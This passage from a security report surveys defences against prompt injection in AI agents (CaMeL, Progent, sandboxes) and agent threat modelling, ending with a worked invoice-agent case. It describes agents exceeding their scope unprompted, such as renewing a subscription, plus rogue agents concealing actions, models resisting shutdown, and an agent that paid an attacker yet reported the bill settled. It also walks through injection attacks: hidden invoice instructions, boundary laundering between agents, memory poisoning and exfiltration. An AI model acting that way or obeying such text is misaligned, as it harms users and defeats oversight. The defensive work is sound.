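Both rules restrict which abilities an agent can have at the same time. In another approach, the agent keeps all its abilities, but how it will use them is decided before it reads anything untrusted.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The model receives only this request and the tool descriptions. It writes a plan to open the email, extract the address and send the reminder. The harness then carries out only those three steps, so it won't forward the whole inbox even if the email contains an instruction to do so.

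A simpler version fixes only the list of tools. The model reads the user's request and chooses the tools it needs, and the harness removes the rest. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested this filter on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. It cut the attack success rate from 57.7% to 6.8%, but the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack also fell, from 83.0% to 73.1%. The filter can't help when the task and the attack need the same tool, such as when an attacker tells an agent that has to email Bob to email the attacker too.

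### Keeping two models apart

A model still has to read the email to find Bob's address. If the planning model reads it, it may follow instructions injected into it and write a new plan. In April 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but it leaves all reading of outside content to a quarantined model that has no tools.

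The harness stores the quarantined model's output under a label, such as "summary 1". The privileged model can direct the harness to show summary 1 to the user without reading it, so an injection inside the summary can't reach the model that can use the tools.

An attacker can still corrupt the data the plan uses. For example, a malicious email can cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. The plan then runs as written but sends the message meant for Bob to the attacker. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) credits researchers at Google DeepMind with finding this flaw in his design.

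### How CaMeL tracks data

In 2025, the same researchers proposed a remedy called CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". It combines a fixed plan and two models with information-flow control, which tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts where it may go.

The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. It stores the results in variables and never passes them to the privileged model. When the program needs Bob's address, the interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which must return its answer in a fixed format.

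The interpreter also labels every value. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but they describe data, whereas Hardy's capabilities grant access. One label records a value's sources and another records who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Anything derived from a value inherits its labels, so Bob's address, which came from an email, remains untrusted even after the quarantined model extracts it.

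Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that checks the labels. A policy for changing a password might accept only a password that the user supplied. A policy for email might allow messages to known addresses automatically and require the user's approval for any other address. A message to the attacker's address would then need approval, however convincing the original email was. A policy can also block a private document from being sent to anyone who isn't permitted to read it.

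The design also has a privacy benefit. The privileged model needs to be good at planning, so it will often run on a provider's servers, but the provider never receives the contents of the user's emails. A smaller quarantined model could run on the user's own computer.

### Rules on each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer of software between an agent and its tools. The software compares every tool call with a list of rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs, and blocks any call that no rule allows. It checks only these calls and does not restrict what the agent's model reads.

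In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request alone, and they allow only a search for that email. To complete the list, the agent needs new permissions to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, and the language model proposes them. Later it proposes a tighter rule that allows Slack messages only to the user.

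This model has read outside text, so an attacker could influence its proposals. Progent handles this with a solver, a program that checks whether one set of logical conditions implies another. Proposed rules take effect automatically only if the current rules already allow every call the new rules would allow. Any other proposal is an expansion and needs approval. If an injected email leads the model to propose a rule that allows sending mail to a stranger, the solver detects the new permission and Progent holds the change.

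Shi and colleagues prove from this that an agent's permissions can't grow without approval, a property they call monotonic confinement. The proof doesn't show that the first rules were narrow enough, or that whoever approves an expansion judges it well. A company can also add permanent rules that the rules for a single task can't override.

### Results on AgentDojo

The table gives results for agents running GPT-4o. Task completion is measured without attacks.

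| Design | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Task completion, undefended | Task completion, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool filter | 57.7% | 6.8% | 83.0% | 73.1% |
| CaMeL | 57.7% | 0% | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| Progent, first rules only | 39.9% | 2.5% | Not given here | Maintained, according to Shi and colleagues |
| Progent, with updates | 39.9% | 1.0% | Not given here | Maintained, according to Shi and colleagues |

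The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the undefended rates differ between the two papers, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues copied CaMeL's published figures when they couldn't fully reproduce its results. Still, the agent completed far fewer tasks with CaMeL when there was no attack. During an attack, it completed 54.5% of its tasks with CaMeL and 50.0% undefended.

Progent's result comes mainly from its first rules, not from the property that Shi and colleagues proved. They assumed a careless user who approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, so the approval step stopped nothing. After the first rules were set, the agent depended on the language model not to propose harmful permissions. A careful approver should improve the protection. Only 6% of the updates needed approval, few enough that a person might read them.

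A 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo is weaker evidence than it appears. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also got 0% with a language model that removed suspicious text from tool results, and the agent still completed 74.1% of its tasks. They called the benchmark's attacks weak and recommended testing with adaptive ones. The case for CaMeL rests more on its design than on its score, although Ma and colleagues also found in *AutoDojo* that defences of this type held up better than filters under adaptive attack.

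Agents built this way still fail many ordinary tasks, even with newer models. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, with no attacks. It completed 49. In 22 others, the plan ran but didn't do what the user wanted, and policies blocked the remaining 26. A company that adopted such policies would have to loosen many of them or ask employees for frequent approvals.

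### What the 2026 designs add

CaMeL checks a policy only when the plan reaches the tool call that the policy covers. Suppose a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan has no approval step, CaMeL may run an hour of analysis before blocking the disconnection. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the whole plan before any tool runs. It maps the plan's possible paths and uses a program called a model checker to search every path for a violation. If the checker finds a violation, CaMeLoT sends the path that contains it back to the planning model so the model can write a new plan.

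CaMeLoT also allows rules about order and completion, such as requiring the agent to eventually close every ticket it opens. In one test, it caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. But Nikolaou and colleagues designed the test around rules that CaMeL can't easily express. CaMeLoT can't replace the checks during the run, because nobody knows in advance who will have access to a shared file when the agent uses it.

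A more serious gap appears when agents call one another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. An orchestrator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then told a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an injection in the database. The orchestrator and the database agent kept to their plans, but the orchestrator pasted the summary into its instruction to the notification agent, whose privileged model treated the whole message as a trusted request. The notification agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to an outside address.

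Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more agents if any tool returns untrusted data and nothing separates data from instructions between the agents. The proof assumes that users can ask an agent to pass one tool's result to another, which most useful systems allow.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. One contains the instruction, and the interpreter blocks tool results from entering it. The other contains data that the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time across five models without CaMeL. The rate fell to 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL and to zero with multi-CaMeL. With 949 attempts per model, zero successes are still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4%. No attack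 succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, another sign that these attacks are weak.

In a separate test of professional tasks, individual CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Planning without seeing the data may therefore reduce completion less as models improve. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion by only 3.2 points more than individual CaMeL on average.

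Other designs base more of the decision on fixed labels. SEAGENT, from *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), uses mandatory access control, in which central rules apply that neither the agent nor its user can override. It labels each tool by how sensitive and how private the tool's data is. A tool that reads received emails, for example, is labeled highly sensitive and personal.

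All these designs are easier to apply to tools with narrow functions than to a shell, the program through which a coding agent runs commands. A rule for an email tool can name the permitted recipients, but a single shell command can read files, change them and contact a server. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's main principle and Progent to a shell, and neither adaptation clearly reduced attacks. Progent also cut task completion by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. The paper limits its conclusion to its own adaptations, and its version of CaMeL left out most of the original system.

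### Sandboxes and outbound limits

A coding agent therefore needs another layer that limits the commands themselves. A sandbox restricts the files, programs and network connections available to whatever runs inside it. The company might give the agent a copy of one project and block access to everything else on the machine. An outbound limit lets the sandbox contact only listed addresses. OpenAI warns that a shell with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls. For example, an agent barred from using the email tool could still upload the file with a command.

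The sandbox can block a connection to an unlisted server without interpreting the command, whether the agent, a poisoned skill or an ordinary bug caused it. It therefore also gives some protection against malicious code, which a check on the model's tool calls may miss.

But a sandbox can't distinguish legitimate from harmful traffic on a permitted connection. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the agent may send email, an injection can make it send confidential data in a plausible message. A website on the allowlist can cause the same problem if it lets anyone upload files, because the attacker may have an account there. A narrowly scoped token can at least limit which data the agent can leak.

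The limit must also cover every component that can reach the network. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a 2025 demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's coding tool. A web page with instructions in tiny type led the agent to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace. The agent then sent them out by having a second agent open a malicious site in a browser. Restricting the first agent's shell would not have blocked the second agent's browser access.

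For agents that must browse the web, Meta suggests allowing only URLs that came from a trusted source and none that the agent built itself. This prevents the agent from adding stolen data to the end of a link, but it also rules out many ordinary searches.

### What the guarantees assume

CaMeL's central guarantee concerns control flow, the choice and order of actions. Untrusted data can't add an action that wasn't already in the plan, but it can still affect which of the planned actions the agent takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, if the plan is to refund customers who report a broken item and send everyone else a standard reply, a customer can get the refund by lying.

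The guarantee also assumes that the user is honest and that the request and tool descriptions are trustworthy. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions before it writes the plan, so a poisoned tool description could reach the model that CaMeL protects from emails and web pages. A false memory could reach that model too if the harness includes the memory with the request.

Deleting a user's words once the agent no longer needs them is a partial defense against dishonest users. Willison describes a car dealer's chatbot that translates a customer's question into a database search, then deletes the question, including any demand for a large discount, before the model writes its reply. The customer's text could still affect the search, so the software has to restrict what the model may search for.

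CaMeL's protection against data theft also depends on its policies. Someone has to write and update them, and decide when to ask the user for approval. According to Willison, the DeepMind researchers wrote that CaMeL doesn't fully solve prompt injection, partly because of this work and because users grow tired of approving actions. The interpreter must also have no bugs that would lose a label. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that features of Python, such as its error handling, make it hard to give strong guarantees about data flow.

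None of these designs protects an agent from false data, such as a wrong delivery date that the quarantined model extracts correctly. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks on an agent's written answers and attacks that make it prefer one permitted option over another. An agent asked to buy the best printer under $200 might choose the attacker's printer without breaking any rule about tools or prices. The email assistant that left out a contract deadline could still do so under CaMeL if the user asked for a summary and the quarantined model wrote a bad one.

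### Tasks that don't fit a fixed plan

Planning in advance works well for a task such as sending Bob a reminder, but poorly for working through Alice's to-do list, because the agent has to read the list to find out what to do. CaMeL treats the list as data, so the privileged model can't turn its entries into new actions. An agent using Progent can act on the entries, but only by requesting more permissions, and the request looks much the same whether Alice or an attacker wrote the entry.

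Debugging has a similar problem, since each test result determines the next step. So does browsing, where the agent can't choose a button before it has seen the page. Even a predictable task may fail if the planning model isn't given the format of the data it will receive. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of each tool's output before their agents worked reasonably well.

The company can split some of these tasks between two agents. One reads the outside material and proposes actions in a fixed format, and the other carries them out after a person approves the list. Meta acknowledges that its rule is hard to apply to a background process that runs all night, and that human approval may be disruptive or ineffective there.

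### Use in real products

Closing the route by which data can leave is probably the simplest of these measures and the most common in products. Willison lists data leaks in more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and several versions of Copilot, and reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually in this way. Those fixes came after someone had found the leak, and they don't protect a user who later connects a new tool that can send data out another way.

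The evidence for the more elaborate designs comes mainly from benchmarks. CaMeL's code is public, and Nikolaou and colleagues built on it, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues consider its custom interpreter a heavy burden for developers. Progent is easier to add because it can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools. Shi and colleagues connected it to two widely used frameworks, LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, but only for tests. Meta gives hypothetical examples of the Rule of Two and no figures on how its own products follow it. Claude Code still relies on a classifier by default.

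## What changes in threat modelling for agents

A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong in a system, who could cause it, and what stops it. A security team needs one to decide which limits an agent should have, because few companies can put every agent behind CaMeL or have a person check every email. Most teams already have a threat modelling method for ordinary software, and much of it still works, but it relies on assumptions that don't hold for agents.

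### A conventional threat model

Suppose an online shop lets customers request refunds through a form. The team first draws a data-flow diagram showing the customer, the program that handles the form, the orders database and the payment company, with arrows for the data that passes between them. The team then marks the trust boundaries, one between the customer's browser and the shop's servers and another between the shop and the payment company.

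For each part of the diagram, the team then works through STRIDE, an acronym for six kinds of threat that two Microsoft engineers listed in 1999. The table applies them to the form and to an AI agent that replaces it, answering customers' emails and giving refunds.

| Threat | With the refund form | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone logs in as another customer | A message falsely claims to come from the shop's stock agent |
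| Tampering | Someone changes the refund amount on its way to the server | Someone changes a tool's description after the shop approved it |
| Repudiation | A customer denies having requested a refund | The log names an employee for something the agent did |
| Information disclosure | An error page reveals a stranger's address | The agent puts a stranger's address in a reply |
| Denial of service | A flood of requests blocks the form | The agent repeats a task until it has used up its budget |
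| Elevation of privilege | A customer reaches a page meant for staff | A customer gets the agent to use access that only staff should have |

STRIDE still describes most of the harm an agent can do, but it's weaker at identifying the cause. A team that considers whether someone could tamper with a customer's email may well answer no, because the email arrived exactly as the customer wrote it. But the email could still contain a prompt injection that leads to a leak, an unauthorised refund or a wasted budget.

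Some harm doesn't fit any of STRIDE's six threat categories. When OpenAI's invoice agent tried to renew a subscription, for example, nobody had attacked anything. OpenAI still recommends using STRIDE where it suits the system, alongside other frameworks.

### Four assumptions

The first assumption is that code follows set paths. The program behind the refund form can look up an order, check the date, and pay or refuse, so the team can trace every route through it. An agent that chooses among ten tools at each of five steps has 10^5, or 100,000, possible sequences, without counting the different inputs it could give each tool. Nobody can review all of those, so the team has to examine what the agent's tools could do together, including dangerous combinations such as the lethal trifecta. Fixing the agent's plan in advance makes its paths traceable again, but this only works for predictable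 tasks.

Conventional threat models also assume that data and instructions are separate. Databases can enforce this with parameterised queries, but language models have no equivalent. The team should therefore treat everything the agent reads as a possible instruction, and ensure none of it can authorise an important action by itself. The team should review the diagram's arrow from the inbox to the agent as carefully as it would a login page.

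Another assumption is that an authenticated caller intends its request. When the payment company receives a refund request with the shop's valid key, it assumes that the shop wants to give the refund. Web developers have known exceptions to this for years, such as cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. Sites can block this by requiring each request to include a secret value from their own pages, which the malicious page can't read. This defence doesn't stop a manipulated agent, because it has every secret that the genuine agent has.

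OpenAI would instead have each access request establish who or what is acting, on whose behalf, for what purpose and within what limits, and how another system can verify this. Purpose is the hardest to verify. A token for one task only approximates it, because the token records what the agent may do but not why.

Finally, a conventional threat model assumes that components stay as the team reviewed them. Ordinary software also changes, but usually through a release that someone can hold back. An agent's behaviour can change without one, for instance when a remote server rewrites a tool description, the provider updates the model or the agent saves a memory. The threat model therefore needs a list of changes that trigger a new review. OpenAI's list includes new tools, wider access to data, more autonomy and a different execution environment. OpenAI also wants any newly exposed action blocked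 until the responsible person has reviewed it. Memory may change in every session, which is too often for any team to review, so the agent's limits have to hold whatever the memory contains.

Agents break all four assumptions, but I would not weigh them equally.

The most important change is that text an agent reads as data can also act as an instruction. Even before agents, Hardy's compiler acted on requests its owner didn't intend, and every company that installs updates has dealt with changing components. An agent's freedom to choose its own steps would mainly affect reliability if an outsider's text could never act as an instruction.

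### From input to effect

For agents, OpenAI recommends tracing a path through the system instead of reviewing its diagram part by part, as a conventional review does. The team starts from a low-trust input, traces how it could lead the agent to a consequential action, and identifies the independent boundary that would still limit the result after an attacker has fooled the model.

In the shop, one path runs from a customer's email through the agent's context to the refund tool and then to the payment company. The boundary could be a refund limit in the payment software. Another path runs from the same email to the order lookup and then to the agent's reply, which might contain someone else's address. The refund limit doesn't protect this path, so it needs a different boundary, such as a login before the agent can open an order.

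An agent has far fewer paths from untrusted input to an effect that matters than possible sequences of tool calls. If the shop's agent has four kinds of untrusted input and three such effects, the team has 12 combinations to consider, and several will share a boundary. The list of effects should include what the agent tells people, which is easy to leave out. An agent can do serious harm without changing any record, as the email assistant did when it left a contract deadline out of its summary.

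OpenAI also suggests modelling separate components first, starting with credentials, the environment where the agent runs, the gateways that check its requests, and its tools. This saves work when several agents share a component. The team still has to trace the whole path afterwards, because a path can be dangerous even if each component passes its own review. In the Now Assist attack, for example, both agents worked as ServiceNow had designed them to.

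An attack path in a threat model is a prediction that the team can test by putting a harmful instruction into otherwise useful material and letting the agent read it. The agent's own report isn't enough to show that the boundary blocked the harmful action, so the team should check the affected system.

### Reach and blast radius

OpenAI's guide defines three measures for deciding which agents need attention first. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact. The effective blast radius is the harm the agent could still do even if every enforced control works. The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before an independent person or system has to make another decision.

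Suppose the shop's agent has a reachable surface that includes opening every order, emailing anyone and giving refunds of up to $50. If the shop then requires a login before the agent opens an order and applies the $50 limit to each customer's total, the effective blast radius becomes much smaller. A customer can still lie to get $50, though, and the agent can still send someone a false or offensive email.

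A $50 limit on each refund may still allow larger total losses. Someone with 1,000 customer accounts could collect $50,000 without a person approving any of the refunds. If the payment software stops all refunds after $2,000 in a day until a person has reviewed them, the most the shop can lose in a day without that review falls to $2,000, with no change to the agent's prompt, model or tools.

These measures have weaknesses. OpenAI gives no scale for comparing different kinds of harm, so a team has to judge for itself whether losing $2,000 is worse than leaking 500 addresses. The effective blast radius also depends on controls working, and a control may have a gap nobody has noticed. The team can estimate the radius again, assuming the most important control has failed. If the result is disastrous, the agent needs another control or less access.

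The same measures are useful after an attack. OpenAI bases an incident's severity on the effective blast radius and the completed effect, including what changed, what is still active and whether other agents may be exposed. An injection that the model followed but the payment software blocked would therefore count as less severe than a small transfer that went through.

### The agent as a threat source

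In 2026, agents exceeded their scope in incidents with no attacker present, so the agent itself belongs among the threat sources, along with outsiders, dishonest users and suppliers.

US government guidance now calls such events "SI control incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the government's current term for AI. The guidance, published on 16 October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. The system is therefore the source of the incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

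The guidance treats an action caused by a prompt injection as instructed, because an adversary directed it, so a manipulated agent falls outside the definition. An executive of the security company Mitiga criticises this exclusion in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He also objects that the guidance covers monitoring the model, harness, host and network but omits identity, including the tokens an agent uses to act on other systems.

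It helps investigators to know whether an attacker manipulated the agent or the agent misjudged its task, because in the second case they would otherwise search for planted text that doesn't exist. The difference matters less when the team is choosing limits. A daily refund limit works in both cases, and at the start of an incident the team may not know which happened.

### OWASP's list, ATLAS and MAESTRO

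A team that has traced its paths still needs a way to find what it has missed. OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 as a shared list of the main risks. The announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario), briefly describes each risk but doesn't match it to a control. Most of the controls in the table come from the checks in OpenAI's guide.

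| OWASP entry | Mechanism | Control |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Text the agent reads turns it away from the user's task | Untrusted content can't authorise sensitive actions |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | Limits on each tool's inputs, and tests of tools in combination |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with stolen or excessive authority | Short-lived credentials for one task, with tested revocation |
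| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, skill or outside agent is harmful or becomes harmful | An inventory, fixed versions and a review of each change |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Text leads the agent to run harmful code | A sandbox with outbound limits |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | False information affects later tasks | Provenance labels, separate stores and no sensitive action based on memory alone |
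| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges or alters a message between agents | Authentication, signed messages and refusal of repeats |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One false signal sets off errors in a chain of systems | Enforced limits on steps, spending and delegation |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve a harmful action | An approval screen that ordinary software fills in |
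| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent pursues its own aims or conceals what it does | Limits and logs outside its control, and a tested way to stop it |

The entries overlap. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use the GitHub MCP exploit as their example of a supply-chain problem, but the attack, which Invariant Labs demonstrated, also involved an injected instruction and a token with too much access. It could equally be listed under ASI01 or ASI03. Counting incidents by entry would be a poor way to find the most common risk, and a team that assigned each attack to a single entry might fix only one of its causes.

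The list also leaves out most of what a particular company needs to know, including which entries apply to its agents and how much each could cost. It is written for people who build and run agents, so it is less useful to website operators who have to decide whether a visiting bot is genuine.

Hundreds of people contributed to the list, and its reviewers included staff from NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also report that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services refer to OWASP's earlier work on agent threats. This is good evidence that experts find the work useful, but the announcement includes no test of whether teams find more threats with the list than without it.

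ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, is a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques used to attack AI systems. It follows the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer networks. A team can use it to plan realistic tests, or to describe an attack in terms that other companies will recognise. Its case studies, drawn from real attacks and researchers' demonstrations, show that particular techniques have worked, but not how often. Because the catalogue is organised around what attackers do, it's little help with failures that involve no attacker, such as an agent renewing a contract without being asked.

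MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in February 2025, comes closest to a full method for threat modelling. It divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the environment where agents interact. The team looks for threats within each layer and then across layers. This helps with a complicated system of many agents, but a small company with one email assistant may find seven layers excessive. The layers alone also don't show how much an agent can do before someone else has to decide. Published examples show that people can apply MAESTRO to particular products and protocols, but they don't test whether it finds more threats than STRIDE does.

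OWASP's list, ATLAS and MAESTRO are largely complementary. A team could trace its own paths, check them against OWASP's list for missing mechanisms, and use ATLAS to design the tests. MAESTRO is worth the extra work when several agents or suppliers make the paths difficult to trace.

### Old faults or new ones

Security specialists disagree about how much of this is new. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that once AI began taking actions, "the nature of security changed forever". OpenAI is more restrained, and says identity management, zero-trust architecture (which doesn't grant access just because a request comes from inside the network) and secure software development should be familiar to security leaders.

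There is a good case that most security faults in agents are old access-control faults. The confused deputy problem dates from 1988. A narrower token would have prevented the leak in the GitHub demonstration, and the ServiceNow flaw that accepted an email address in place of a login would have been just as serious in a program without a language model. On this view, a company could remove most of the danger by applying the access rules it already has.

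Even perfect access control wouldn't have protected the user whose assistant hid a contract deadline, because the assistant was allowed to read the email and write the summary. Prompt injection also has no complete fix. Testing changes too, because an agent that correctly refuses an unauthorised request today may accept the same request tomorrow, which a conventional program normally wouldn't do. Even if an agent resists 100 randomly chosen attacks of one kind, its true failure rate for that kind could still be as high as about 3%.

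In January 2026, NIST asked for public comment on AI agent security. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-5), published in May, found that commenters widely agreed that agents present novel security threats. They also widely agreed that the basic principles and practices of cybersecurity remain relevant, though these will need adapting.

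The first of those findings is weaker than it looks. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) focused on novel risks rather than those that agents share with other software. Its first question was about the "unique" threats to agents, so people who answered it were bound to describe something new. The request also invited responses from developers, companies that use agents and security researchers, many of whom have something to sell or a research field to promote. The agreement on existing principles is more informative, because the request also gave commenters a chance to say where current practices might not be appropriate.

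Some responses raised problems well beyond access control. *FLI NIST RFI Response Security Agents* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, cites research on models that resist being shut down. Conventional threat models don't account for this behaviour.

A NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, attended by more than 400 people, raised practical reasons for companies to change how they detect and investigate attacks. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss a prompt injection. Isolating one machine may also fail to contain an agent that works through several connected services, and investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because the system can respond differently the next time.

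Even so, NIST plans to extend SP 800-61, its existing guidance on responding to incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part of the extension would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. Building on existing guidance fits the evidence fairly well, because most of the measures that limit the damage are old, even though its cause is partly new. The largest changes are in testing and investigation.

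The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which made the request, is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, according to NIST's page of that title. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions an executive order directing agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. Anyone searching for the centre's guidance may need both names.

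Companies shouldn't count on a steady supply of that guidance. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a version of the same Associated Press story, adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The centre did help write the October practices, so it hasn't stopped contributing to guidance altogether.

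### What the readiness surveys can support

Articles about agent security often quote two figures to show that companies aren't ready. In Cisco's report, 29% of organisations said they were prepared to secure the agents they planned to use. According to a briefing from the group behind AIUC-1, a security standard for AI agents, 21% of executives had complete visibility into what their agents could access and do.

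Both figures are self-reported, and nobody inspected the agents. Someone who says their company is prepared may never have tested whether it can revoke a token, and a more careful colleague who has found problems may say it isn't prepared. The figures also measure different things. "Complete visibility" is a demanding standard, so the other 79% could include companies that monitor nearly all their agents as well as companies that monitor none.

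The organisations that published the figures also have an interest in them. Cisco sells AI security products, and the group behind AIUC-1 benefits when companies decide they need a standard. The numbers may still be right, but a CISO should check who the respondents were, how they were chosen and exactly what they were asked before using either number in a budget request.

The figures show at most that many of the people surveyed doubted their own organisation's readiness. They can't show that 71% of companies are insecure, or that a company in the other 29% is safe. A company can learn more by counting its own agents and checking how many have a named owner, a current list of what they can reach, and a tested shutdown procedure.

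## A worked threat model for an invoice agent

A company wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent will read supplier emails, check each invoice against the company's orders, ask the supplier's agent about anything unclear, and pay. The company and its agent are invented, and every figure about them is illustrative.

Similar threat models already exist. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies its list of agent threats to systems with several agents. *Case Studies*, which builds on that guide, covers an agent that reimburses employees' expenses. Its scenarios are plausible threats, not records of real incidents.

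### The task and its inputs

The agent is authorised to pay invoices of up to €5,000 from approved suppliers when the goods have arrived and the amount matches an order. It may also ask suppliers questions, but it may not place orders, renew contracts or add suppliers. The company writes these exclusions down so that software can enforce them.

In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out paying invoices. A cautious company would have the agent prepare payments for a person to release. The company in this example wants payments to be automatic, so its threat model has to show how much it could lose.

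| Trust | Input | What the input may decide |
|---|---|---|
| High | Payment rules and the supplier register, which only finance staff can edit | Whom the company pays, and into which account |
| High | Purchase orders and delivery records | Whether the company owes the money |
| Medium | Replies from a supplier's agent that has proved its identity | Details of that supplier's invoices, such as a missing reference number |
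| Low | Emails, invoices and other attachments | Which order the agent looks up |
| Low | Memories drawn from outside material | Nothing about a payment |

### Tools, credentials and effects

In the first design, the agent has tools for reading the mailbox, looking up orders, messaging suppliers' agents, saving memories and making payments. The payment tool accepts any account number and pays up to €5,000 without approval, at most ten times an hour. The agent uses one long-lived credential for everything. The company should replace it with a short-lived token for each service, with read-only access to the orders database.

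Most obviously, the agent could send money to the wrong account. It could also change a supplier's bank details, reveal the company's prices to an outsider, or leave a genuine invoice unpaid and report no problems. A payment limit would not prevent the last two.

### Four paths to a false payment

The table traces four attacks on the first design and gives the boundary that the company should add for each.

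| Path | What happens | Boundary that should stop it | Evidence that it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in an invoice | The agent pays the attacker's account instead of the supplier's | A separate payment service pays only accounts in the supplier register, which the agent can't edit | A refusal in the payment service's log, and no such payment in the bank's records |
| Forged supplier agent | An impostor confirms a false invoice or asks about prices | The harness connects only to listed agents, using keys that the company got when it signed the contract | A failed identity check in the connection log, and no order data sent |
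| Changed payment tool | An update redirects the money after the agent has made a correct request | The harness runs only the approved version, and the bank accepts only registered accounts | A blocked update, and a daily match between approved requests and the bank's records |
| False bank detail in memory | The agent saves an attacker's account number as the supplier's and uses it weeks later | The payment service takes the account number from the register, never from the agent | The money reaches the registered account while the false memory is still in place |

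*A2AS* (2025) describes the first path, in which a hidden instruction makes an invoice assistant swap a supplier's account number for the attacker's. It notes that employees can't be relied on to check every invoice at scale, and suggests that a person confirm sensitive values such as bank accounts. A filter is a poor substitute for that confirmation. In one test by Ma and colleagues, the attack was a complete, ordinary-looking bill, which the PIGuard filter passed unchanged. The agent paid the attacker and reported that it had settled the bill.

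On the second path, proof of identity keeps out impostors but doesn't ensure that the supplier's answers are true. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) found a similar limit in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which relies on signed mandates for purchases. Instructions in product descriptions changed how the shopping agent ranked the products before anyone signed, so the purchase had a valid signature but wasn't what the user wanted. The invoice agent therefore needs a matching order even when a genuine supplier's agent vouches for the invoice.

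Because of the third path, the account check has to run outside the payment tool. If the tool does the check, a malicious update can remove it, much as an update to postmark-mcp added a hidden recipient. The agencies' guidance describes a related scenario, in which an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses. The attacker gains the agent's excessive access, then changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The company had reviewed the agent's permissions only once, at deployment.

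False information can also stop an agent from raising a warning. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) includes a test in which an agent checks invoices for fraud and encounters a planted note, presented as accounting guidance, with instructions to dismiss certain mismatched bank accounts. Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) shows the delay that makes such attacks hard to trace. In its test of an AI travel agent, a hotel owner added a fake official notice to the hotel's database entry, and the agent later told another customer that the competing hotels had lost their licences.

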